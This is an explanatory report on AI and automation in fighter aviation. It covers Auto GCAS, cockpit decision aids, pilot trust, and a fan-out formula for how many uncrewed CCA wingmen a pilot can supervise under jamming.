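In the original research, a program trained specifically to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, beat it in about 97 per cent of games, and a human amateur then learned the same trick. Browne and colleagues also mistakenly attribute that win rate to amateurs. The program's success may be worse news for an air force than wins by amateurs would be, because an enemy who captured or stole a copy of a wingman's software could train against it at leisure, and any weakness found would exist in every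 aircraft running that software.

### What the developers answer

Shield AI has not published a point-by-point reply to these objections, but its announcements partly answer them. In a February release on its selection for the CCA programme, Shield AI (2026) conceded that autonomy in real combat conditions "is hard" and pointed to more than a decade of building and testing. It said Hivemind can respond to unexpected conditions and complete missions "without human intervention". In June, when it won a production contract, Shield AI (2026) described several autonomous aircraft working together "under human supervision".

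Human supervision partly addresses the objection, because a pilot can question a doubtful track before a wingman fires at it. But the pilot can do this only while the link works, and only with the information the wingman sends. Of the company's claims, the one about unexpected conditions matters most under jamming, but the company offers no test results for it.

According to UA.News, Shield AI also expects that the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. That would be faster than retraining hundreds of pilots, and it would limit how long an enemy could exploit any trick it discovered. But the update would come too late for the first aircraft to face the trick. It could also introduce a new fault, and one night leaves little time to find it.

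Browne and colleagues want the Air Force to buy only as many CCAs as it needs for experiments until the software has proved it can handle all three problems. The Air Force has chosen to move faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, Anduril and General Atomics received production contracts in June 2026, and the service wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032. That decision is easier to defend if the first aircraft rely on a pilot to identify targets and decide whether to attack, because the flight tests support delegating manoeuvre far more than judgement. A trial in which CCAs had to find unfamiliar opponents with their own sensors, through jamming and decoys, would address the critics' concerns better than another formation flight.

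## What can AI do for a pilot who still flies the aircraft?

A pilot who stays on board to identify targets and decide whether to attack can still hand other work to software. A fighter's computers already combine data from its sensors, calculate missile ranges and, on some jets, take over the controls to prevent a crash. The crash-prevention software is the best documented of these aids, and it uses conventional automation rather than machine learning.

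### Software that pulls the aircraft up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) keeps a working aircraft from flying into the ground. Such crashes often happen because pilots black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too long on something else. According to Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, these crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

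Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, an official Air Force account, describes how the system works:

1. A computer continuously predicts the aircraft's path.
2. It compares that path with a profile of the ground ahead, which it builds from terrain data stored on board.
3. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground.

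To wait until the last safe moment, the software has to know how much height a recovery will use. At constant speed, a pull-up from a dive uses

h = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where v is the speed, n is the load factor and γ is the angle of the dive. At 250 m/s and 5 g, this comes to about 210 m from a 30-degree dive and 750 m from a 60-degree dive. If the jet also needs a second to roll upright, the totals are about 340 m and 970 m. Without a recovery, it would hit the ground in 2.7 or 4.5 seconds. A real system adds a safety margin, but the pull-up still comes very late.

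*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) explains that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) deliberately waits until after the point at which a human pilot would have pulled up, so it rarely disturbs someone who is flying low on purpose. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions", the system's main job, third.

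In May 2016, a trainee lost consciousness while practising a combat manoeuvre in an F-16 over the south-western United States. He woke to hear his instructor repeating "recover" and saw the ground approaching fast. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had already begun the recovery, and he then pulled up as well.

Software alone flew that jet for a few seconds. Pilots can override Auto GCAS, but an unconscious pilot can't, so the aid briefly became a replacement. The Air Force had therefore given software control of a crewed fighter in a life-or-death situation years before an AI agent flew the X-62A. This was an easy case, though, because pilots almost always want to avoid the ground. They may have good reasons to disagree with software about which aircraft to shoot down.

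### How many pilots has it saved?

The most recent figure comes from the manufacturer. On 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary credited the system with saving "at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16 aircraft", according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The count includes one more pilot than aircraft because one jet was a two-seater.

Hobbs, who works at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and Li gave the same totals in 2023. The laboratory's page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists only 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Either there have been no new F-16 saves in three years, or nobody has updated the public figure.

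What counts as a save is also debatable. Asia Times reported that the Air Force Safety Center reviews each claim, which can take up to three months. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents between 2016 and 2021 that the Safety Center attributed to the software, but Lockheed Martin was sure of only one.

Air Combat Command also reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure over 103 test flights. If the pull-ups were independent, there is 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 560. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes is an estimate, not a measured result.

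Even a proven aid takes years to reach every aircraft. Taiwan's air force plans to have the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). Lawmakers pressed for the system after a pilot disappeared on a training flight in January 2026. The air force has said a computer failure may have caused that crash. If so, Auto GCAS might not have helped.

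### Aids for the fight itself

Other aids help with the tasks of an air engagement, from detecting an aircraft to firing at it. Most of those in service follow rules engineers wrote in advance, while most AI versions are still being tested.

| Aid | Status in December 2026 | What the pilot still does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | In service | Judges what the combined picture means |
| Missile range display | In service | Decides whether and when to fire |
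| AI advice on when to fire | In test; flown on a Gripen E in 2025 | Decides whether to follow it |
| Radar warnings and automatic decoys | In service | Manoeuvres, and sets how much is automatic |
| AI that identifies and jams unfamiliar radars | In development | Would set limits or approve its actions |
| AI that evades missiles | In test on the X-62A | Could hand over control and take it back |
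| AI controller outside the cockpit | In test, with simulated sensor data | Follows or questions its directions |
| AI adviser for the whole battle | Proposed | Would fly the aircraft and choose among its suggestions |

Sensor fusion combines several sensors' reports of one object into a single track. A radar measures distance well but direction less well, while an infrared sensor measures direction well but can't measure distance by itself. At 100 km, a radar accurate to 0.5 degrees misplaces a target sideways by about 870 m, compared with about 87 m for an infrared sensor accurate to 0.05 degrees. The combined track therefore uses the radar's distance and the infrared sensor's direction. The F-35 does this automatically, and its pilot sees one symbol where an older display might have shown several.

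Fusion is riskier when it combines reports of identity. Suppose friend and enemy are equally likely, and a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time reports an enemy. The chance that the aircraft is hostile is then 90 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality raises it to 98.8 per cent (odds of 9 × 9 to 1). But if the second report is only the first one sent back over a datalink by another aircraft, the chance is still 90 per cent. Software that counts the repeated report as new evidence understates the risk of error by a factor of about eight.

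Threat ranking then puts the tracks in order of urgency, and the nearest enemy doesn't always come first. An aircraft 60 km away and closing at 600 m/s will arrive in 100 seconds, while one 40 km away and closing at 200 m/s will take 200 seconds. A useful ranking also depends on which missiles each aircraft may carry and whether its radar is tracking the pilot's aircraft. Existing systems use fixed rules for this. A trained model might detect that several aircraft are manoeuvring as a group, but it would be harder to explain why it ranked one of them first.

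Advice about a missile shot depends on what the target does next. Suppose a missile averages 1,000 m/s for 60 seconds and so travels 60 km. If the target keeps approaching at 300 m/s, the pilot can fire from 78 km. If the target turns away at the same speed as soon as the pilot fires, the maximum is 42 km. Fighters have long displayed such limits. At ranges between the two, the pilot has to guess how the target will react. AI might help with that guess, because it could learn from thousands of simulated engagements. Saab's Gripen E flights with Centaur were too few to show whether such advice improves on a pilot's own judgement.

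Electronic-warfare aids identify the radars pointing at an aircraft and help defeat them. A warning receiver compares each signal with a library of known radars, and a dispenser can release decoys automatically. Matching fails when a radar isn't in the library or has a secret wartime mode. Developers want AI to recognise an unfamiliar radar from its behaviour and choose a way to jam it. That would be valuable, but a pilot would have very little chance of checking the answer in the seconds available.

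Some software could serve either a pilot or an uncrewed jet. Defense One (2026) describes Have Remy, a Lockheed Martin and Air Force project in which an AI on the X-62A evaded a simulated missile. A participant said the software could run on an uncrewed aircraft or become one of a pilot's tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that AI agents on the same aircraft flew 27 intercepts over eight flights in April 2026, using live data from an infrared sensor. An infrared sensor needs no transmission from either aircraft, so a pilot could use a similar aid under emission control.

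The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by a Spanish EF-18 pilot, argues that the pilot should fly while AI only diagnoses threats, gives warnings and suggests defensive manoeuvres. The one exception is that the AI takes control when the aircraft's survival requires it. That exception could grow, because an AI might save the aircraft with a turn hard enough to make the pilot black out, and the article raises the question of whether it should then be allowed to fire weapons. Auto GCAS avoids this problem because it has only one manoeuvre and returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe.

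### What makes pilots trust an aid?

Fighter pilots opposed Auto GCAS at first, according to Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on it (Space Daily, *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue*). Their opposition mattered because they could turn the system off.

In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) found that the system's test pilots trusted it because it didn't pull up when they had the situation under control, its manoeuvre resembled the one they would have chosen, and training let them see that it was reliable. Test pilots aren't typical of pilots in general, though, and some of them had helped to develop the system.

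Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) then interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, using prepared questions that left room for follow-up. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the team visited bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. Such interviews are more useful for learning why pilots switch a system off than for estimating how many do.

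The largest sample comes from an online survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* used it to test a version of the technology acceptance model, in which people's willingness to use a system depends on how useful and easy to use they find it. Even a random sample of 142 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and pilots who answer a survey about Auto GCAS may like it more than those who ignore it. The survey also measured what pilots thought rather than what they did in flight, so it can't show, for example, whether some now take more risks near the ground because they expect the software to save them.

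*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a Canadian case study, tracked trust through the phases of a flight. It used about 200 hours of data from a two-seat light aircraft that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, usually with a safety pilot or a remote pilot supervising. Two test pilots and three engineers watched recordings of their own tests and rated their trust from 0 (none) to 1 (absolute). They also rated how much trust they needed to let the software continue, and they took over when this threshold rose above their trust.

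| Phase | What happened to the threshold | What the test pilots did |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low, because little could go wrong | Sometimes took over because the software was too slow |
| Take-off | Rose with speed and workload | Kept a hand over the switch that disengages the autopilot |
| Cruise | Settled at a new level while trust slowly grew | Relaxed, and saw the software hold its path better than they did |
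| Landing | Rose fastest and reached its highest point | Kept a hand ready to take over |

The pilots didn't always judge the software by its performance. In tests that rocked the aircraft back and forth, they accepted larger movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control. They also took over while taxiing out of impatience rather than concern for safety.

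These results make sense, but they are weak evidence. Five people reconstructed their feelings afterwards, partly from their own body language on video, and most of the authors work for Ribbit, the company that makes the software. The aircraft was a slow light plane and was not under fire. If the pattern holds in fighters, pilots will be most inclined to take over when danger and workload are highest and they have the least attention to spare for flying by hand.

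When a cockpit has several aids, one bad aid may damage the pilot's trust in the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports an experiment in which Lyons and other researchers made some drones in a group look different from the others, but found no evidence that this helped fighter pilots keep trusting the reliable ones. The sample was small, and Lyons thought the scenario might not have given pilots enough reason to treat the drones differently.

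### Trusting too much, and getting out of practice

Hobbs and Li write that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. A pilot with this bias may act on a wrong warning, or miss a real danger because no warning came.

In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew shot the jet down and killed both airmen. A British inquiry said one cause was that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The crew decided whether to fire, but had little time and little reason to doubt what the screen showed.

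Telling pilots to check everything isn't a good answer either. Suppose an aid labels 1,000 aircraft as friendly or hostile and gets 950 right. Suppose also that a pilot checks every label and catches half of the 50 errors, but wrongly rejects 4 per cent of the correct labels. The pilot then fixes 25 labels and spoils 38, which leaves 937 right, fewer than the aid gets alone.

Suppose the aid marks 100 labels as doubtful, and 40 of its 50 errors are among them. If the pilot checks only those labels, as accurately as before, the pilot fixes 20 and spoils two or three, and the number of correct labels rises to about 968. An aid that shows its confidence can make the same pilot more useful. But the confidence has to be accurate, and an enemy's decoy may produce a label that is both wrong and confident. This count also gives every error the same weight, although shooting down an airliner is far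 worse than letting one bomber go for another minute.

Loss of skill builds up more slowly. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators pointed to the pilots' lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. A fighter pilot who always sees a fused sensor picture may similarly lose practice in building one from separate radar and infrared displays. Much less evidence on this exists for combat aids than for airliners. Regular training with the aids switched off is still a cheap precaution, since a war is likely to degrade some of the information the aids use.

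Auto GCAS deals with overtrust and undertrust mostly by doing little. It acts late, its one manoeuvre is easy to recognise, and the pilot can override it. Hobbs and Li add that it shouldn't distract the pilot with unnecessary explanations, and that pilots should be able to adjust its risk tolerance for each mission. They cite a pilot who thought a single mistake would probably lead other pilots to turn it off.

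Late intervention by the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) works because only one sensible action is left by then. Evading a missile in its last seconds is similar, so Auto GCAS is a fairly good model for it. But advice about which target to attack is useful only while the pilot still has several options, so the pilot can reasonably disagree with it. A targeting aid will therefore always seem wrong more often than Auto GCAS does, even if it is just as well made.

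Pilots may also leave software in charge when they could override it. In December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system, which lands a civil aircraft when its pilot can't, activated in service for the first time, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure. The pilots were conscious but left it engaged as a precaution, AIN (2026) reported. They may well have been right, because a lack of oxygen impairs judgement. In combat, though, a pilot may find it just as easy to leave the software in charge when it is wrong.

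### What jamming does to an aid

An aid on board the aircraft needs no datalink to communicate with the pilot, so jamming can't block or delay its warnings or the pilot's overrides. If a remote pilot had to order the pull-up through a geostationary satellite, a jet in the 60-degree dive would lose another 104 m of height during the minimum delay of 0.48 seconds.

Jamming can still degrade the information the aid uses. Two aircraft 20 km apart can work out the distance to a target 100 km away by comparing the directions their infrared sensors measure. If each direction is accurate to 0.05 degrees, the distance is accurate to about 600 m. If jamming cuts the datalink between them, each pilot has only a direction, and may have to reveal the aircraft by turning on its radar to measure the distance. Auto GCAS carries its own terrain data but also needs accurate navigation, because a false position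 could lead it to use the data for the wrong place. Hobbs and Li say that hardware and software checks guard against unsafe commands. Those checks would need to cover commands caused by bad navigation data.

An aid outside the cockpit loses most of this advantage. Autonomy Global's *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* describes Starsage, an AI controller that checked pilots' reports against the mission plan and a simulated sensor feed, then told them that enough aircraft were ready. It could relieve busy human controllers, but only when its directions reach the pilots.

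The Joint Air Power Competence Centre raises the same issue about AI that runs on remote servers. It notes that the AlphaDogfight agents used a rack of computers too large for a fighter, although the X-62A has since carried AI agents in flight. Air forces may again be tempted to run AI remotely as models become more powerful. In that case, the pilot should at least have a smaller version on board and should practise with it before an enemy cuts the link to the larger one.

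## How does a pilot command uncrewed wingmen, and how many?

Uncrewed wingmen give a pilot more to do than a decision aid does. While flying a fighter, the pilot must also give the wingmen orders, check that the orders arrived and notice when a wingman needs new orders. The radio link and the pilot's attention both limit how many wingmen are useful.

### One order from the cockpit to the drone

In the bomber intercept, the pilot might send a wingman ahead to look at the unknown aircraft. The order goes through five steps:

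1. The pilot selects a wingman, a task ("investigate") and a track on a cockpit display.
2. The fighter's computer turns the selection into a short message, and the datalink sends it.
3. The wingman's mission autonomy checks the order against its fuel, weapons and limits, then plans a route and chooses which sensors to use.
4. Its flight autonomy works the engine and control surfaces to follow the plan.
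5. The datalink returns the wingman's status, such as its position, speed and progress with the task.

Aerospace America (2026) reports that US Air Force officials call these "intent-based commands". The pilot states the aim, and the software works out the steps.

The message can be short because the wingman already holds most of the details. In The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*, Major General Scott Jobe gives the example "fly formation off me", with the parameters already established. If planners have set the spacing and height before take-off, the radio only has to carry the choice of task. A 40-byte order takes 1.6 milliseconds at the 200,000 bits per second that Ghashghai gives for Link 16. Four wingmen each sending 50 bytes of status every second would use less than 1 per cent of that capacity. The link could therefore support many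 more wingmen, as long as the pilot doesn't ask for video.

The pilot needs to know from a wingman's reply whether it received the order, whether it can carry it out and whether it has started. A wingman that is low on fuel may receive an order but be unable to reach the bomber. If the display confirms only that the message arrived, the pilot may count on help that isn't coming.

An attack takes at least one more exchange. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who works on these aircraft at Air Combat Command, told the forum covered by Aerospace America that software can identify threats and recommend attacks, but operators still confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the weapon. He attributed this to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, though the directive's text is less strict and allows some weapons to select targets themselves. In test flights at Eglin Air Force Base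 in Florida, the AI agents also had to request permission before each simulated shot. The pilot's first order may go out while the link is good, but the request and the approval have to get through later, when the wingman is closer to the enemy and probably to the enemy's jammers.

The Air Force has tested the end of this chain separately. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, engineers first checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's weapon commands precisely. A YFQ-44A then fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Firing at a digital target can test whether the command releases the missile, but not whether the operator would identify a real aircraft correctly.

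### A common socket for the software

Steps 3 and 4 may use software from different companies. The Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) sets a standard for how mission autonomy software connects to the rest of the aircraft. Linking four mission programs to five types of jet would take up to 20 different connections without a standard, but only nine with one, because each program and each jet has to meet the standard only once.

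In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had put this into practice on both of its first CCAs. It paired mission software from RTX Collins with General Atomics' YFQ-42, and Shield AI's with Anduril's YFQ-44 (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*). Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase of fighters, said this proved that the service was not locked into a single vendor.

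Running one program on each jet is limited evidence that the programs are interchangeable. A flight later that month was a better test because it used both programs on one jet. Tyler Gavin, an Anduril engineer quoted by Aerospace America, said that flight autonomy took the YFQ-44A to its test area, where Hivemind carried out a series of set tasks. Control then switched in flight to Anduril's own mission software, which repeated them. This is the manufacturer's account, but the switch is a demanding demonstration because an error could have left the jet without a plan in mid-air.

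A-GRA doesn't guarantee that two programs will respond to an order the same way. If both are told to patrol an area, one may turn towards an unknown aircraft at 80 km and the other at 50 km, and both may be within their limits. F-16 pilots came to trust their collision-avoidance system partly because they learned exactly what it would do. A pilot who has learned to work with one company's software may have to start again with another's, even though the buttons and the aircraft are the same. The standard also doesn't connect incompatible radios, such as the stealthy links of the F-22 and F-35.

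Gavin said Anduril deliberately didn't build a ground station with a stick and throttle for flying the jet remotely. That is reasonable for air combat, because delay hampers a remote pilot, but it means the operator can't take over the flying if the mission software misbehaves and can only give the jet a different order.

### From a tablet to a purpose-built wingman

An F-22 pilot first commanded another jet in flight on 21 October 2025, according to StratPost's *F-22 Commands Drone During LMT, GA-ASI MUM-T Tests*. Some reports give a date in November, when the companies announced the flight. The other jet was an uncrewed MQ-20 Avenger, which stands in for a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) in tests, and both flew over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The pilot gave orders on a tablet connected to a module in the F-22 that can run software from outside companies. L3Harris supplied a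 Banshee datalink for each aircraft.

General Atomics paid for the event and, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, described the mission as "hypothetical". The test showed that the equipment could connect the two jets, but not that an F-22 could use the link in a war. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* notes that extremely strict limits on the F-22's radio and sensor emissions have made it hard to connect even to other crewed aircraft. The companies did not report how far away an enemy could have detected the Banshee signal.

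The same two types flew together again in February 2026, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. This time, government autonomy software ran on the F-22 itself, and the pilot used an interface called Bashi, made by Autonodyne. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* says this matters because using a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard, as a General Atomics vice-president had admitted.

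The orders were also closer to combat. The pilot told the MQ-20 to manoeuvre, change its route, fly a combat air patrol and deal with a simulated threat. In AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22 for Mock Combat* (2026), General Atomics' president said the drone's software used its onboard sensors to make independent decisions. General Atomics didn't name the type of tactical datalink used or publish figures on how quickly the pilot could give an order or how often an order failed.

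In a May 2026 test, a pilot sitting in a parked F-35 used a tablet to send orders through a low-orbit satellite to an airborne MQ-20 drone, which sent back its location, altitude and velocity (*F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The test is good evidence that short orders can travel beyond the horizon. Because the pilot wasn't flying, it gives no evidence about the workload of commanding a drone in flight. The arrangement was closer to control from a command centre than to two aircraft fighting as a team.

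The October 2026 flight was the first of the four to use an aircraft built as a CCA. An F-22 and a YFQ-44A took off from Edwards and met in the air, and the F-22's pilot sent an updated mission plan over a tactical datalink, according to Libertad Digital's *El futuro del combate aéreo pasa una prueba fundamental* (2026), which cites Air & Space Forces. The demonstration lasted several hours. The drone's software interpreted the pilot's instructions and performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026).

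It remained a test of one pilot with one drone. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* reports that the Air Force still has to establish, among other things, how the drone performs under electronic interference, what it can do when messages stop and how pilots will authorise weapons. The four flights show steady progress in sending orders from a cockpit to a drone, but their published results don't cover how an order would get through jamming or what happens when one pilot has several drones to watch.

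### Emerald Flag

The Emerald Flag exercise may begin to fill that gap. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* on 3 December 2026 that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown roughly 1,785 miles from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall in Florida. Their arrival is the only public result so far.

MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes an earlier, smaller exercise at Creech in which CCAs worked with crewed aircraft. Boeing's MQ-28, which isn't part of the US Air Force's CCA programme, had also taken part in Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific. Emerald Flag usually concentrates on networks and on command and control, so it is a suitable place to test whether orders and status reports still get through when many aircraft share the radio spectrum.

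Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Air Force unit that works out how to use CCAs, said in September that the exercise would be small. He said it would still be the first live test of the whole CCA chain and the first time CCAs joined older and stealth fighters in an attack on enemy air power. He hoped that pilots would start to trust the aircraft, and he wanted answers to basic questions, such as "Does the button I push to say ‘target’ work properly?" The Air Force was still testing such basic functions, so it is some way from knowing how many wingmen a pilot can command in a battle.

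### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study how people control robots have a simple way to estimate that number, called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to check on it and give it a new order. The estimate is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a wingman can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the estimate is 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 wingmen per pilot. While the first works alone, the pilot has time to deal with the other four.

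Jamming can make orders take longer to give and shorten the time a wingman can be left alone. If half of all exchanges fail and the pilot has to repeat each failed one in full, an order takes two attempts on average, so interaction time rises from 15 to 30 seconds. The wingman may also need attention sooner, because without other aircraft's sensor data its plan goes out of date faster. If neglect time falls to 30 seconds, fan-out drops to 30 / 30 + 1 = 2.

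These figures assume that the operator does nothing else, but a fighter pilot also has to fly, watch for missiles and fight. Over a full cycle, each wingman takes up this share of the operator's time:

interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time) = 1 / fan-out

A pilot who can give only a fraction a of their attention to the wingmen can therefore direct about a × fan-out of them. The table assumes that a is 40 per cent. The times are illustrative, not measured.

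| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out with full attention | Wingmen for a pilot with 40 per cent to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to the area in formation | 600 s | 15 s | 41 | 16 |
| Fighting with a good link | 60 s | 15 s | 5 | 2 |
| The same, but the pilot needs 10 s to catch up with each wingman | 60 s | 25 s | 3 | 1 |
| Fighting with a badly jammed link | 30 s | 30 s | 2 | 0 |

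A claim that one pilot can control a given number of drones therefore means little unless it includes the task. A pilot may find sixteen wingmen easy to lead across an ocean but impossible to command in combat. In the last row, even one wingman needs half of the pilot's time, which is more than the pilot can give it. The wingman then has to fight with less direction, take a simpler job or return to base.

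The formula also uses averages, but in battle the demands on a pilot come in bunches. If four wingmen each find a target at the same moment and the pilot takes 15 seconds over each approval, the fourth request waits 45 seconds before the pilot looks at it. In that time, an enemy closing at 600 m/s comes 27 km nearer.

The obvious remedy is a group order. The pilot could approve an attack on a particular flight of four enemy aircraft once, and the mission autonomy would decide which wingman takes which target. The wingmen would still be semi-autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's directive. This cuts four approvals to one, but if the pilot misidentifies the group, the error applies to all four aircraft. If an air force requires a separate approval for every shot, the time the pilot needs for checking will limit the number of wingmen, and better flying software will do little to raise it.

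### What flight tests have measured

The closest thing to a published workload trial comes from a team at Eglin that uses XQ-58 Valkyries, small uncrewed jets roughly the size of a CCA. The team began with navigation and safety checks, then flew one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range. According to Aerospace America, an F-15E and an F-16 later worked with two autonomous XQ-58s in a two-against-two scenario. The main aim was to understand the pilots' workload and awareness while they managed both their own aircraft and the uncrewed ones.

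The number of drones is uncertain. Airforce Technology's *USAF F-16, F-15 pilots in human-machine teaming demo* describes an F-16C and an F-15E at Eglin controlling two XQ-58s each, and FlightGlobal's *F-15E and F-16C fighters control four XQ-58s in US Air Force tests* also gives a total of four. The accounts may describe different flights, or one may be wrong, but in either case the ratio was one or two drones per crewed jet. The F-15E also has a second crew member who can share the work, unlike the single-seat F-22 and F-35.

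Major Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot on the team, said the team came away with recommendations for showing pilots the software's planned actions and progress. He gave no workload scores, error rates or reaction times, so the test can't confirm the estimate of two wingmen in a fight, although its small numbers are compatible with it. McMullen also said that creating the AI agents was easier than connecting them to old hardware and datalinks. That fits the formula, because a clumsy connection makes every interaction take longer, however capable the agent is.

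Larger ratios come from plans and scenarios rather than tests. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history* describes a plan to pair 1,000 CCAs with 500 fighters, or two per fighter. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* describes a scenario in which a single F-15 or F-35 has ten. To command ten, a pilot who can spare 40 per cent of their attention would need a fan-out of 25. With 15-second interactions, each wingman would have to operate alone for six minutes between interactions, long enough for two aircraft closing at 600 m/s to cover 216 km. Ten wingmen are therefore plausible only if they can fight most of an engagement by themselves or take orders as a group.

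Army helicopter crews have faced a similar problem. Major General Cain Baker, who commands the US Army's aviation centre, says in Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors* that adding several tablets and data feeds to a cockpit is the wrong approach. He compares drones with the crewed scout helicopters that once flew ahead of attack helicopters. A scout crew knew how to move around a threat and didn't call "every two seconds", and he wants drones to work the same way. In terms of the formula, he wants a longer neglect time, which helps more than a neater display if the display is already fairly quick to use. With a neglect time of one minute and an interaction time of 15 seconds, fan-out is 5. Cutting the interaction to 10 seconds raises it to 7, while stretching neglect time to three minutes raises it to 13.

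More capable software can also take more of the pilot's attention. In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who has flown CCA trials writes that the hardest part was the sudden change from pilot to "something like a dog handler". Test pilots learn to treat unexpected behaviour as a fault and stop. But an autonomous wingman may do something unexpected because it has found a better tactic, so the article argues that operators should judge surprises on their merits. It proposes a manual for supervising such software, with risk estimated using probabilities and the operator's available attention included as an input.

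The proposal to count attention is good because the same wingman may be safe to supervise on patrol and unsafe to supervise during a missile attack. The advice to judge each surprise is harder to follow in a fight. If a wingman suddenly turns across the pilot's path, it may be distracting an enemy or about to cause a collision, and the pilot has perhaps two seconds to decide. It is better to rule out some behaviour in advance, such as coming too close to a crewed aircraft. The wingman could also send a reason with its change of plan ("evading missile"), which takes a few bytes and saves the pilot from guessing.

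### Cockpit or command centre?

Either a fighter pilot or a command centre can direct uncrewed wingmen. The CSIS study, by Benjamin Jensen and three US colonels, compares the two approaches. A pilot can respond faster to changes in the fight ("tactical responsiveness"), while a command centre sees the whole campaign and can concentrate aircraft where they matter most ("operational effectiveness").

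Two of its examples show the difference. In one, a flight leader with CCAs meets more enemy fighters than expected. She orders the CCAs to jam and harass them while the crewed aircraft pull back and regroup. She needs to act at once, and a distant commander would first have to learn what she can already see. In the other, enemy fighters are heading for a valuable friendly aircraft hundreds of miles away, a threat a flight leader might not know about. The command centre could send the CCAs to protect it and leave the F-35s to carry on without them, at greater risk.

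The study works through three imaginary campaigns, and its preferred controller changes with the mission:

| Mission | Who directs the CCAs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking out enemy fighters or attacking air defences | Pilot in the formation | The enemy's reactions quickly change the plan |
| Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles | Command centre or radar aircraft | Ships, missile batteries and aircraft all have to work together |
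| Planned attacks on supply routes | Command centre | The strikes have to fit in with other long-range weapons |
| Searching an area for mobile targets | Flight leader | Nobody knows beforehand where the targets will be |
| Supporting troops in battle | Controller on the ground with the troops | The situation on the ground changes fast |

This division is sensible, but it comes from reasoning about scenarios, not from trials, and the scenarios assume fairly good communications. Both sides can still support their forces from space, and the study calls for pilots to have fast, high-capacity links. Heavy jamming would change some of the answers. A wingman's link to a nearby fighter is much harder to jam than its link to a distant ground station, so the cockpit may be the only source of orders. A command centre can get around this for planned attacks by sending its orders before the CCAs enter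 the jammed area, but not if the plan has to change partway through.

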